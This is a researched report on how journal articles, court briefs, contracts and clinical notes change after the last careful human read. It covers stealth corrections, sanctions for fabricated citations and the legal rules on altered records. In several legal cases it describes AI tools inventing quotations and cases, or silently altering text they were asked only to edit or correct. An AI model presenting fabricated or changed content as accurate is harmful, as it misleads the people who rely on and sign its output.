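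However, checking a proof protects only the version the author reads. One author told Daily Nous that they had sent Straive 47 corrections to a third proof and received a fourth that looked identical. Others found new errors in each "corrected" proof, so they could no longer rely on passages they had already checked. An author at *AI & Society* checked everything before approving the final proof, but the article came out a few days later with some references missing and others out of alphabetical order. More than five weeks later, the journal had not fixed them. Checking a PDF proof also doesn't ensure that the web version is correct, and another author said theirs displayed incorrectly.

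Errors are harder to catch when the altered sentence still makes sense. Suppose an author writes "Not all the patients improved", and a copy editor, human or AI, changes it to "All the patients did not improve". The second version can mean that nobody improved. It has no typo, and an author who remembers the intended meaning may not notice the change. A commenter on the Daily Nous post, signing as HRL, says that philosophers often choose their punctuation and word order to rule out a second reading and that, in HRL's experience, even the best copy editors sometimes undo those choices.

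HRL suggests that journals send a list of changes along with the proofs. Without one, the author of a 9,000-word article has to compare all 9,000 words with the accepted manuscript. If production has made 60 changes, a list lets the author decide on those 60, and it would flag the sentence about the patients even though it reads well. The list would have to be a diff of the two texts, because a tool that altered a sentence by accident may not report the change. It would also have to leave out differences that come only from the new layout, or the important edits would be lost among thousands of line breaks.

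### Gene names that became dates

Nobody has published an error rate for AI in journal production. The closest measured precedent is an ordinary spreadsheet feature that corrupted research data for years. When a user types or imports the gene name SEPT2, Microsoft Excel can interpret it as a date and display "2-Sep". The cell then holds a number that stands for the date, such as 42615 for September 2, 2016, so changing the cell's format to text doesn't restore the name.

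Zeeberg and colleagues described the problem in *Mistaken Identifiers* (2004). In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (2016), Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta measured how often it reached publication. They used a program to search the supplementary spreadsheets of papers in 18 journals from 2005 to 2015 for gene lists containing dates or similar conversions, then confirmed the results by hand. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel files, 704 (19.6%) had errors. *Gene name errors*, a 2021 follow-up by Abeysooriya and colleagues, found them in 3,436 of 11,117 papers (30.9%). The follow-up covered a wider set of journals, so the higher rate doesn't show that errors became more common.

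Both percentages count every paper with at least one damaged name, even if it is a single date in a list of 20,000 genes, and most of these errors probably left the papers' conclusions intact. The conversions also usually happened on the authors' own computers, before acceptance. They are relevant to later changes because authors, reviewers, editors and production staff all had a chance to notice them, and in at least a fifth of these papers nobody did. A date in a column of gene names is also far easier to recognize as an error than a plausible wrong word in a paragraph.

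In 2020, the committee that names human genes announced new symbols for the affected genes, so that SEPT1 became SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 became MARCHF1. Microsoft added a setting to turn off automatic conversions in 2023, 19 years after Zeeberg and colleagues' paper. Users have to change the setting themselves, and doing so doesn't restore gene names that Excel has already replaced in published files.

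### Changes after publication

Articles can also change after publication. In March 2024, René Aquarius, a researcher in the Netherlands, reported suspicious overlapping patterns in a figure from a 2016 paper on the blood-brain barrier. A month later, a new figure had replaced it without any note, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Stealth corrections’* (2024). The journal published a formal correction that July, after Aquarius complained publicly.

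Aquarius and others then began to collect such cases. They recorded changes they had noticed themselves, checked the social media accounts of research misconduct investigators, and searched PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published papers, for phrases such as "no erratum" and "stealth". In *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature* (2024), Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues reported 131 affected articles published between 2005 and 2024. According to Physics World's *Seen a paper changed without notification?*, 92 of them had changes to their content, such as the figures, data or text. After the researchers drew attention to the cases, publishers retracted 11 of the articles, restored the original version of 17, attached expressions of concern to nine and formally corrected five.

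A single cancer journal accounts for 76 of the 131 cases. Of the 32 cases that Aquarius and colleagues added in 2026, however, 19 come from the publisher MDPI and concern the record of the editorial process. In 16 of those, MDPI had moved an article out of a special issue whose editor was also one of the article's authors. The researchers suspect it did this to stay under a limit on such articles set by a major directory of open-access journals. MDPI disputes that this counts as a correction, since the science in the articles did not change.

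Some of the silent changes removed traces of AI use. Early versions of ChatGPT had a button labeled "Regenerate response", and some authors accidentally copied the label into their papers along with the chatbot's text. *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature* (Glynn, 2024) found the phrase in 58 of 500 papers that showed signs of undeclared AI use. In five cases, the phrase later disappeared from the published article without a proper correction notice, although one of these articles eventually received a notice. Predatory Publishing's *Elsevier changed a published paper without any explanation* describes one of these removals. The authors had admitted using an AI tool, but the revised article still did not disclose it. In another case, the journal replaced the phrase with a statement that the authors had used AI only for proofreading, but that statement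 later disappeared too.

Two stray words can be the only visible sign of a larger problem, and deleting them can hide it. In a *PLOS ONE* paper that Glynn discusses, the phrase appeared in the reference list and prompted a check of all 76 references. Eighteen did not seem to exist, and the journal retracted the paper. If someone had quietly deleted the phrase first, readers would have had less reason to check. In all these cases the authors had used AI before acceptance, and nothing suggests that AI made the later deletions.

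Elsevier confirmed that AI was involved in a summary that misrepresented the findings of chemist Madison Williams-Hoffman. Her team had used 51 measurements to study radioactive particles from British atomic tests off Western Australia. In March 2025, she discovered that Elsevier had placed AI-generated questions and answers directly below the published article's abstract, Times Higher Education reports. The answers described the study as based on three measurements, apparently because the AI had confused it with earlier research that the paper cited. Williams-Hoffman said she would dismiss a paper in her field that analyzed only three samples.

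Nobody had told her about the feature, and it took several weeks and many messages to get the error corrected. Elsevier later deleted the whole section, again without telling her. The company said it had labeled the text as AI-generated, provided links to the sources and run the trial with human oversight. A label warns readers, but someone who read only the top of the page would still have been given the wrong number.

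### The rules for correcting a version of record

Publishers' policies generally require a visible notice for an important correction. Cambridge University Press' *Corrections, retractions and removals for journals* calls it a corrigendum if the author was responsible for the error and an erratum if the journal or publisher was. The notice is free to read, and it and the article link to each other. By this rule, a significant error introduced by production software needs an erratum, whether or not the software used AI. Authors look responsible for the mistake unless the notice makes clear that they weren't. One commenter on Daily Nous advised the *AI & Society* author to request a correction that says plainly that the errors arose in production.

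The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, expects journals to have a way to correct articles after publication. Its guidance favors a correction over a retraction when only a small part of an otherwise reliable article is wrong. NISO's scheme treats a corrected version of record as a separate version, whether the author, the publisher or a processing step caused the error. A newer NISO recommendation, from 2024, covers how publishers should communicate retractions, removals and expressions of concern so that databases display them too, but it does not cover ordinary corrections.

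Publishers' practices don't always match their policies. Elsevier told Retraction Watch in 2024, "We do not correct articles without a formal notice." Aquarius and colleagues' 2026 update listed further Elsevier articles in which an image had changed without a notice. Elsevier retracted them four to 12 months after someone had noticed the change. The rules also apply mainly to the article itself. Williams-Hoffman's article was correct throughout, so it needed no erratum, and readers who had seen the false summary received no notice.

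Publishers also disagree about which changes are too small to announce. One journal's policy, *Post-publication changes*, doesn't require a formal notice for changes to typographical errors, formatting, minor grammar, authors' names and affiliations, or funding information, though it still requires a transparent process. Aquarius and colleagues count silent changes to affiliations and funding statements as stealth corrections. MDPI now publishes a "minor correction" for changes that don't affect the science.

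The psychologist Julia Rohrer, who once had a missing middle initial added to a paper without a notice, told Retraction Watch that she doesn't object to silent fixes of that kind. But a publisher that relies on the exemption for trivial changes has to judge correctly which changes are trivial, and "Regenerate response" would have looked like a typographical error. Aquarius and colleagues want submission systems to log every change publicly, however small. Rohrer would combine a complete version history with clear guidelines on which changes need a notice, since readers don't have time to follow up every small correction.

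## What happens when a legal document is changed after the last careful read?

A journal article passes through the publisher's software after its author has approved the proof, but a court filing usually goes straight from the lawyer to the court. The lawyer signs after the editing is finished. If an AI tool rewrites a brief after the last careful read and the lawyer files the new version without reading it, the signature covers words that nobody has checked.

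Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, had collected about 1,600 court documents with AI errors from 35 countries by June 2026, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Typically, someone asked a chatbot for legal authorities and it invented some. A smaller group of cases involves text that a person had already written or checked. Judges can order lawyers to explain how such a document was produced, so the order of events is clearer than in the publishing disputes. But the explanations come from people who hope to avoid punishment, and judges haven't believed all of them.

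### Briefs that nobody reread

Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent, sued over unpaid wages and commissions, lost without a trial and appealed. Presiding Justice Edmon's opinion in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025) describes how her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, prepared the appeal briefs. He wrote the first drafts, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and used other AI tools to check the results for errors. He then filed the enhanced briefs without reading them.

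The opening brief had 23 quotations from earlier cases, and 21 were fabricated. Most of the cases were real, so looking up their names would not have exposed the problem. The brief attributed one quotation about repeated requests for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) to a decision that never mentions summary judgment.

Mostafavi said he had used Claude, Gemini and Grok as well as ChatGPT. Mixon, a managing attorney at the same court, writes in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that the tools amplified each other's fabrications. Edmon's opinion doesn't trace which tool added what, so it establishes only that 21 false quotations remained after the AI checks.

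The AI changes came after Mostafavi's last read, but he may have authorized some of them. He told the court he had relied on AI "to support citation of legal issues", which suggests he wanted it to do more than improve his prose. The court fined him $10,000, sent its opinion to the State Bar and rejected the appeal on its merits. It awarded the other side nothing for the fabrications, because the opposing lawyers had apparently not noticed them until the court raised the issue.

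In *Brooks v. Lowe's*, a Louisiana personal injury case, a brief was changed after a person had checked it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* quotes Judge Jerry Edwards Jr.'s May 2026 order. The plaintiff's lawyer, a Mr. Wilkins, had Claude generate the brief and gave it to a human law clerk, who found invented quotations. Wilkins told Claude which ones were wrong, asked it to correct them, and filed the new version without review. AFP reports that Edwards found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them.

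The clerk had rejected the first version, so Claude did not alter an approved text. Wilkins had also asked for the corrections, but he didn't know that Claude had replaced false quotations with other false ones. A diff of the two drafts would have shown him each replacement, although he would still have had to look up the cases to see whether the new quotations were real.

Edwards fined Wilkins $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but granted part of his motion. Wilkins promised that "a human with a law degree" would check every citation and quotation before future filings. Lowe's had wanted the court to look beyond Wilkins. In April, it alleged that the whole firm had an "unchecked habit" of misquoting the law, according to Mealey's *Lowes Wants AI Sanction Order Expanded To Entire Firm, Citing 'Systemic Issues'* (2026).

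An Oregon case more closely matches a silent, unauthorized change. David Bernstein, a lawyer with about ten years' experience, researched a brief in Westlaw, a legal database, and wrote it himself. He then pasted sections into Microsoft Copilot and asked it to improve the writing. Copilot's version added citations to two cases that do not exist. Bernstein pasted the text back without reading it and sent the brief to two colleagues without mentioning Copilot. One of them trusted his previous work and did not check the citations.

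This account comes from Buchalter's *Response to Order to Show Cause by Plaintiff and Plaintiff's Counsel* (2025), which Bernstein's firm filed in his defense with sworn statements. The firm's policy allowed only approved AI tools and required lawyers to tell their supervisors about AI use and check the output. Bernstein broke all three rules, and the policy had no effect on the brief because its other readers didn't know he had used AI on it.

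### The citation that a manual check missed

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. In spring 2025, the two sides disagreed about how large a sample of Claude's conversations Anthropic had to hand over. Anthropic's expert, Ms. Chen, cited a statistics article to support her answer. At a hearing on May 13, the publishers' lawyers pointed out that the article named in her footnote did not exist and that its supposed authors had never worked together.

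One of Anthropic's lawyers explained the error under oath two days later. According to *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (Dukanovic, 2025), a colleague had found a real article through Google, and Dukanovic gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Claude's citation had the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors.

Claude also introduced errors into two other citations, changing *Computing Necessary Sample Size* to *Sample Size Estimation* and Windward Environmental LLC to "Lower Windward Environmental LLC".

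In Concord Music's *Publishers' Response to Dukanovic Declaration Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), the publishers doubted this explanation, questioning how Claude could have ignored the details of the linked article and made up something else. But Dukanovic mentions giving Claude only the link. If the link didn't contain the title or authors and Claude didn't open the page, it had no source for either.

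These changes came before the final check, so this is not a case of a tool altering an approved document. The legal team opened the article, confirmed that it supported Chen's point, and corrected the volume and page numbers, but nobody noticed that the title was wrong. Chen had reviewed the article too. People can miss an error like this even with the correct text on screen, which matters for any safeguard that relies on a second reader.

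In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called a citation with the wrong title "a plain and simple AI hallucination". She accepted that the article was real and that a person had found it, which made the matter less serious than it had first appeared, but she could not see how a completely different title had survived a manual check. A standing order in the case also required the lead trial lawyer to certify that they had personally verified any AI-assisted content, and nobody had done so.

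Van Keulen struck the paragraph that relied on the article and wrote that the error undermined the credibility of Chen's whole declaration, which was a factor in her decision on the sample. The parties disagreed about the margin of error. By the standard formula for estimating a rare event, Anthropic's proposed 25% would have required about 1 million records and the publishers' 5% about 26 million. Van Keulen chose about 11.3%, which gives the 5 million records she ordered. Both experts had accepted that a figure in that range could be valid, so the citation error may have made little difference to the sample size.

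### Explanations the judges did not accept

A lawyer who says that software altered a finished brief may be telling the truth or looking for something to blame. In *Smith v. Athena*, a whistleblower case against a government contractor in Washington, D.C., the lawyer's account changed.

The plaintiff's side cited nine cases in a brief filed on July 23, 2025, opposing a delay of the trial. Three days later, in a show-cause order in *Smith v. Athena Construction Group, Inc* (2025), Judge Amit Mehta found a problem with every citation. Four cases did not support the point they were cited for, four came with fabricated quotations, and the ninth did not exist.

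Glenn Ellis had written the brief, and Catherine Dorsey, a lawyer at another firm, had signed and filed it while he was traveling. According to Law360's *Atty Sanctioned For 'Reckless' AI Use In DC FCA Case* (2025), Ellis first suspected that Grammarly and ProWritingAid, two programs that correct and polish prose, had put quotation marks around his paraphrases, among other changes. His suspicion was not absurd, since the Oregon case shows that a request for better wording can produce a fake citation.

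In an updated response, however, Ellis said he had used an AI legal research tool to find authorities and had copied its descriptions and excerpts into the brief. The quotation marks were either his mistake or the research tool's. In a sanctions order that October, Mehta, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, found that Ellis had relied only on the research tool and had not checked its results. The errors were therefore probably in the brief from the beginning, and nothing in the order supports the theory that a writing aid added them later. Ellis had to pay the other side's legal costs for two filings. Mehta did not sanction Dorsey or her colleagues, who had not known about the AI.

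Heather Hersh, a lawyer in Texas, also described her use of AI as editing. A federal appeals court had found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in her brief. Her first response did not mention AI. She later told the court that AI had only helped to organize her arguments and break up long paragraphs. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions, Incorporated*, Elrod (2026) wrote for the judges that her account was not credible. They concluded that AI had drafted much or all of the brief and ordered Hersh to pay $2,500.

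The lawyers for Mike Lindell, the founder of MyPillow, gave a different explanation. They had filed a brief with nearly 30 defective citations while defending him against a defamation suit by Eric Coomer, a former executive of a voting machine company. At a hearing, lead lawyer Christopher Kachouroff said he had written a draft, "and then we ran it through AI", and had not checked the citations afterwards. He and his co-counsel, Jennifer DeMaster, later said they had corrected the brief before the deadline but filed an earlier draft by mistake.

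Judge Nina Wang compared that claim with the file names, emails and drafts, and her findings in *Coomer v. Lindell* (Wang, 2025) make it hard to believe. The filed document came from a file labeled "FINAL" and "final revisions". DeMaster had emailed a nearly identical version to Kachouroff the evening before, along with a citation report, and he swore that he had closely reviewed it. No email or draft from that time showed the supposedly correct version. Notes attached to that version said it was completed on April 25, two months after the filing and two days after Wang had ordered the lawyers to explain themselves.

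The content of the "correct" version didn't fit the wrong-draft story either. It named the court as the "District of Cite District", a mistake the earlier drafts did not have, and still contained two errors that Wang had left out of her questions at the hearing. She concluded that the evidence didn't support the story and ordered DeMaster to pay $3,000 and Kachouroff and his firm to pay another $3,000.

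Kachouroff continued to call it an innocent mix-up. In ABA Journal's *Lawyers for MyPillow CEO sanctioned for fake case citations*, he says that DeMaster saved a file under the wrong name and that handwritten edits prove they had reworked the brief. He planned to appeal. He also says he doesn't keep old copies of documents, which left him without the best evidence for his account. Even if he is right, the mistake was a person choosing the wrong file, not the AI tool changing an approved brief.

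### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes lawyers responsible for what they file in US federal trial courts. A lawyer who presents a paper to the court, "whether by signing, filing, submitting, or later advocating it", certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing the law. The lawyer certifies this only to the best of their knowledge, but must first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

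The rule applies to the document that reaches the court, even if the lawyer read a different draft. It applies again when the lawyer later relies on the document, so a lawyer who files a brief in February and argues from it in April has certified it twice. Because the test is whether the lawyer's inquiry was reasonable, a lawyer can break the rule without meaning to mislead anyone.

This is why "the tool did it" has not worked as a defense. A lawyer who says that an AI program added the false quotations is also admitting that they filed them unchecked. Edmon compares AI to a law clerk or junior lawyer, whose work the person signing also has to check. Wang notes that blind reliance on another lawyer can break the rule too. Elrod and Edwards both wrote in 2026 that ignorance of how AI behaves is no longer an excuse, though it might once have earned some sympathy.

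Other courts reach similar results under different rules. The state court that heard Noland's appeal applied California law. Mehta used a federal statute aimed at lawyers who recklessly add to the work in a case. The appeals court that sanctioned Hersh had once considered requiring lawyers to certify that a person had checked any AI-generated text, but dropped the idea because lawyers already had a duty to file accurate papers.

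How an error arose still affects the penalty. Buchalter conceded that Bernstein had violated Rule 11, but argued for leniency because he had asked Copilot only to edit. That seems reasonable, since a lawyer who asks for better wording has less cause to expect new cases than one who asks for research. The firm cited two similar disputes in which, by its account, the judges required extra training instead of a fine. In *Dastou v. Holmes*, a lawyer had asked ChatGPT to check the spelling, grammar and format of court papers and didn't know it had changed anything else. In *Vita Law Offices v. Lockridge Grindal Nauen*, Copilot inserted false quotations during an edit.

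Disclosing a mistake promptly also helps. In a Delaware patent case, a lawyer drafted part of a brief with an AI system called Strongsuit, then edited the draft by jumping from section to section. He missed a one-page section that argued for the wrong meaning of some terms in his client's patent. When he discovered this, he told the other side, and the parties informed the court together. In August 2026, the judge declined to punish him but warned that another AI mistake in the case might lead to sanctions. The other side had already spent time answering arguments that he then withdrew, as Choe-Groves points out in *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*.

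Judges are less consistent about people who sign for someone else. Dorsey avoided a sanction in Washington. But in Mississippi, AFP reports, a judge fined four lawyers a total of $8,000 over AI-assisted briefs that cited nonexistent cases, barred two of them from her court's district for two years, and criticized the practice of "serving as a rubberstamp" for lawyers from elsewhere.

Rule 11 settles who is responsible but does little to prevent errors. A sanction is possible only if someone looks up the quotations, and Noland's opponents apparently didn't. The threat of punishment doesn't always deter even lawyers who have already been sanctioned. In March 2026, Wang found that Lindell's lawyers had again cited a case incorrectly and presented it as binding when it was not. She wrote that her earlier warnings and sanctions seemed to have had "little, if any, remedial impact" (quoted in The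 Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). A further $5,000 sanction followed, according to Reason's *$5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell*. In Charlotin's data, AI errors in court filings rose eightfold over a year, though wider use of AI and closer checking by judges could both have contributed.

### A change slipped into a contract

A lawyer can withdraw a brief and file a better one, but one party can't correct a signed contract alone, because the contract gives the other party rights. The starting rule in US law is that people are bound by what they sign, whether or not they read it. If that were the only rule, a change an AI tool made to a contract just before signing would become part of the deal.

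Courts make exceptions, and most of them depend on who knew about the change. Suppose two companies agree that either can end a supply contract with 30 days' notice, but the signed copy says 90. The usual results are:

| How 30 became 90 | Likely result |
|---|---|
| One side changed it secretly before signing | A court can restore 30 |
| A tool changed it and neither side noticed | A court can restore 30 if there is strong proof of the earlier agreement |
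| One side's tool changed it, and the other side noticed but kept quiet | A court can restore 30 |
| One side's tool changed it, and the other side accepted 90 as a genuine offer | 90 may stand |
| A tool changed someone's copy after both had signed | 30 still applies |

In *Hand v. Dayton-Hudson*, a 1985 decision of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, a retailer was dismissing one of its lawyers, John Hand, and offered him money to give up all legal claims against it. Hand secretly prepared a version of the release that looked like the company's but kept his right to sue for age discrimination and breach of contract. The company signed it without noticing, and Hand sued. The court upheld reformation of the release, in which a judge rewrites a document to match the real agreement, and Hand lost the claims he had tried to keep.

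In *Hennig v. Ahearn*, a 1999 Wisconsin Court of Appeals case, the two sides had exchanged drafts of an executive's pay agreement. The last draft changed a term that affected how much he would receive. Nobody told him, and he signed without noticing. The court held that he could pursue a misrepresentation claim even though he could have read the new wording. People who exchange drafts rely on each other to point out changes, so failing to mention one can mislead as much as a false statement.

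Both cases involved people who knew what they were doing. An AI tool that changes 30 to 90 has no intent to deceive, so if no person knows about the change, there is no deceit for a court to punish. *Hand* and *Hennig* become relevant once someone notices. A manager who sees that the company's software has changed a term in the company's favor, and sends the draft without mentioning it, is in much the same position as one who typed the change.

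The same applies to the side that receives the draft. The American Bar Association advised in 1986 that a lawyer who notices the other side has accidentally left out an agreed term should tell the other side's lawyer. The opinion concerned a human error, but the lawyer who notices the omission has the same knowledge if software caused it.

### When neither side meant the change

The law of drafting mistakes fits an accidental AI edit better. Courts have long dealt with the scrivener's error, in which the person who writes up an agreement gets a term wrong. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US contract law, allows a court to reform the document if both parties were mistaken about what it contained. The test is what the parties had agreed and what they believed they were signing, so it doesn't matter whether a typist, a lawyer or a program made the error.

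Failing to read a document doesn't usually prevent a court from reforming it, which means correcting it to match what the parties agreed. In *Scion Breckenridge v. ASB Allegiance*, decided by the Delaware Supreme Court in 2013, a law firm had drafted a property deal incorrectly, so that the manager would take a share of the profits before the investor had recovered its capital. The investor signed without noticing the error. The manager noticed at some point and said nothing. The court upheld reformation even though the investor had failed to read the agreement carefully. The same reasoning could have applied if an AI tool had moved the clause.

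Reformation has limits that matter more when the editor is an AI tool. The party asking for it usually needs clear and convincing evidence of the earlier agreement, a higher standard than in most civil cases. If the companies have an email in which both accept 30 days, this is easy. If they settled the notice period by phone and the only surviving file has 90 days, the error may be permanent. A lawyer who keeps no old drafts, which Kachouroff says is his practice, would have trouble proving the earlier agreement. Courts also protect outsiders who relied on the document in good faith, such as a buyer who paid more for one of the companies because its contract guaranteed 90 days' notice.

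The hardest case is when only one side is mistaken. Suppose the seller's AI tool changes a price from $50 to $45 while tidying the draft, and the buyer takes the new price for a concession and signs. The parties did not share a mistake, because the buyer meant to agree to $45. A court might still help the seller if the buyer had reason to suspect an error, or if enforcing the price would be extremely unfair. A price of $5 would raise suspicion, but $45 probably wouldn't, so the seller might have to honor it.

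Courts may also have to decide whose knowledge counts when programs make the deal. In *Quoine v. B2C2*, a 2020 case in Singapore, trading software had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the trading platform. The Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known and intended, because the software did only what he had written it to do. It let the trades stand. That approach would be hard to apply to a language model, since no programmer chose the words it changed.

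If a contract is changed after signing, the original terms still apply because neither party agreed to the new text. Under the Restatement, a party who deliberately and fraudulently changes an important term can lose the right to enforce the contract, but a party who changes one by accident does not. The practical difficulty is showing which copy is the original.

### Errors in electronic transactions

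Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Section 10 has three main rules on mistakes in electronic records, which apply if a change or error occurs "in a transmission between parties to a transaction".

The first covers parties who have agreed on a security procedure to detect changes. If one party follows the procedure and the other doesn't, and the procedure would have revealed the change, the party who followed it can avoid the effect of the altered record.

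The second protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's automated system, such as someone who orders 100 printers from a website instead of 10. The person can avoid the order if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The person must also report the error promptly, return or destroy the goods as instructed, and not have benefited from them.

The third rule leaves all other changes and errors to the ordinary law, including the law of mistake, and to any contract terms that cover them.

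An AI edit fits these rules poorly. If the seller's tool alters the price in the seller's own word processor, the change happens before any transmission, so section 10 may not apply. The second rule covers a person's error, such as typing a wrong number into a form, but here the software made the error. In most cases a court would therefore apply the ordinary law of mistake, which requires the same proof of the earlier agreement.

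The first rule could be useful if an AI feature changed the file on its way from one party to the other, such as inside a signing service. But it works only if the parties agreed beforehand on a procedure for checking files. If the two companies had agreed to compare every file they received with the last approved draft, and only the buyer's staff skipped the comparison, the seller could avoid the effect of the altered price.

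## What happens to a clinical note after the clinician signs it?

A hospital's record system automatically locks a clinical note once the clinician signs it, which helps guard against unnoticed changes. But the lock doesn't cover records derived from the note, such as summaries, problem lists and billing codes, and the risk is better documented for those records.

### Locks and addenda

AI scribes now draft many clinical notes from their recordings of conversations between patients and clinicians. UTHealth Houston's *Introducing* describes the usual workflow, in which the clinician reviews the whole draft, corrects it and attests that it "accurately reflects the encounter", and the software then locks the note and keeps an audit trail. Medicare, the US health program for older people, requires the person responsible for a patient's care to review and sign entries in the record. That person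 is accountable for the note whether or not AI drafted it, as Unutzer explains in *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*.

To correct a signed note, the clinician writes an addendum. If the note gives a dose as 50 mg and the clinician meant 5 mg, the clinician adds a line with the right dose. The software attaches a name, date and time to the addendum, and the original figure stays readable. Medicare's manual for claims reviewers likewise requires late changes to be marked as changes, show their author and date, and leave the original content in place.

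This works well for a human reader but less well for software, because the note now contains both 50 mg and 5 mg, and a summarizing tool has to determine that the second replaces the first. The lock is also only a setting in the record system that stops ordinary users from editing the text. An administrator or a program with enough access may still be able to change it.

### US rules on alteration, logs and amendments

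The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main US law on patient data. Its Security Rule requires most doctors, hospitals and insurers to protect electronic records from "improper alteration or destruction", and to record and examine activity in the systems that hold them. The rule doesn't specify what a log entry must contain, so a hospital's log may list everyone who opened a note without showing which words changed.

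The Security Rule also calls for an electronic way to confirm that nobody has altered a record without authorization. This provision is "addressable", meaning an organization can use a reasonable alternative, or in some circumstances none, if it documents why. In January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed removing that flexibility from nearly all of the rule's provisions.

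Under HIPAA's Privacy Rule, patients can ask for corrections to their medical and billing records. The provider has 60 days to respond and can extend that once by 30 days. It can refuse if the record is accurate and complete, but the patient can then file a statement of disagreement. A provider that agrees must identify the affected records and attach the amendment or a link to it, but doesn't have to erase anything. It must also make reasonable efforts to tell others who hold the wrong information and might rely on it in a way that harms the patient. This duty is the closest HIPAA comes to a recall of derived records, but it applies only after a patient asks for an amendment, which a patient who never reads the note won't do.

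A separate set of rules covers the software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies health-record systems, and hospitals need certified systems to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments. Three of its criteria matter most for signed notes. The first requires the system to log users' actions, prevent changes to the log through the software, and be able to detect tampering. The second requires the system to let users produce a report from the log. The third requires a way to attach a patient's amendment, or the provider's refusal, to the record.

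In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove all three, as its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* shows. The proposal would have removed 34 criteria in total. The final rule of October 2026 removes 14 and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, reports that every privacy and security requirement survived, which would include these three. Gayed writes an investment newsletter, so this is weak evidence on a point of law, though it fits the smaller number of removals. The rulemaking never affected HIPAA's own duties, since ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) amends only the regulations on health technology. Most of the rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on October 28.

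The final rule drops the requirement for AI "model cards", as Pennic (2026) notes in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. Model cards are standard descriptions of how a developer built and tested an AI tool. Without them, hospitals may know less about a tool when they buy it, but a model card would not have shown what the tool did to a particular note.

### How an error becomes part of the history

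Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, had a patient with serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. They decided to stop the drug, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus", according to slides Yazdany presented at a National Academies workshop in April 2026.

The slides don't show whether anyone signed that draft or whether the error spread. But suppose a busy clinician had signed it, and other software had then used the note:

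| Record | Entry | Source the software used |
|---|---|---|
| Signed note | Continue tacrolimus | The conversation |
| Referral summary | Current medicines include tacrolimus | The signed note |
| Problem list | Long-term immunosuppressant treatment | The summary |
| Billing code | Z79.621, long-term use of a calcineurin inhibitor (tacrolimus is one) | The problem list |
| Next AI-written note | Patient remains on tacrolimus | All of the above |

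By the last row, a doctor can find the drug in four earlier records. They look like four confirmations, but all depend on one wrong word, "continue". At the same workshop, the emergency physician John Lee called this "laundered history". In Lee's account in *AI in Clinical Practice*, the next AI summary draws on the earlier notes and treats the error as confirmed. Someone who thinks to look might still find a canceled prescription that contradicts the summary.

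An addendum to the first note would not correct every record based on it. A summary that software regenerates each time might include the correction, but a stored problem list or a submitted billing code stays the same until someone changes it. The audio of the visit, which is the best evidence of what the doctor decided, may also be gone. Some AI scribes don't store it, and patients may have trouble getting a recording that does exist. The American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* describes a 2026 ruling in which a Washington judge likened exam-room audio to a doctor's handwritten notes.

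In their editorial *AI Scribes*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) call the scribe a "gateway technology" because its output determines what every later system receives. They argue that researchers have measured how much time scribes save much better than how safe they are. Many scribes fall outside the legal definition of a medical device, so their makers have had little reason to publish safety data. An update can also change the model inside a scribe, so earlier test results may not apply to the current product.

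Sorin and Klang replied with a commentary. They agree, but want researchers to keep following a note after the clinician signs it and check whether the information was still correct when someone reused it, whether anyone fixed it, and whether it affected care. In one of their examples, a scribe leaves out a patient's shortness of breath, so the next clinician may not know that the patient ever mentioned it. In another, a later clinician follows a plan without knowing the reason for it, because the note didn't give one.

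Clinicians were spreading errors by copying and pasting long before AI scribes existed, as Sorin and Klang acknowledge. Pasted text keeps its wording, so a hospital that finds one bad sentence can search for other copies. But an AI summary may turn "continue tacrolimus" into "stable on current immunosuppression", which that search would miss.

One product already has the tools for this whole chain. Galen Growth reports that Epic, a leading US supplier of health records software, offers AI that drafts notes, extracts diagnoses, summarizes charts, writes referral summaries and suggests diagnosis codes. Epic says its chart-summary feature is used more than 16 million times a month as of February 2026, but it gives no error rate with that figure.

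There is still little evidence on derived records. The Taiwanese handover tool that invented body temperatures is a real example, but neither Sorin and Klang nor Coiera and Fraile-Navarro estimate how often errors spread. Neither article describes an AI tool rewriting the signed note itself.

### Error rates in AI-written notes

Researchers have better data on how often errors get into a note in the first place. In an evaluation published in *JMIR Medical Informatics* in 2026, physicians reviewed AI-written notes from real visits and found omissions in 18% of them, according to Medical Economics (2026). *Ambient AI in Medicine*, a blog post by the health-record software vendor Praxis EMR, appears to describe the same study and also reports hallucinations (invented content) in 11.5% of the notes and accidental inclusions in 9.3%. The physicians thought some of the errors could be serious if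 left uncorrected.

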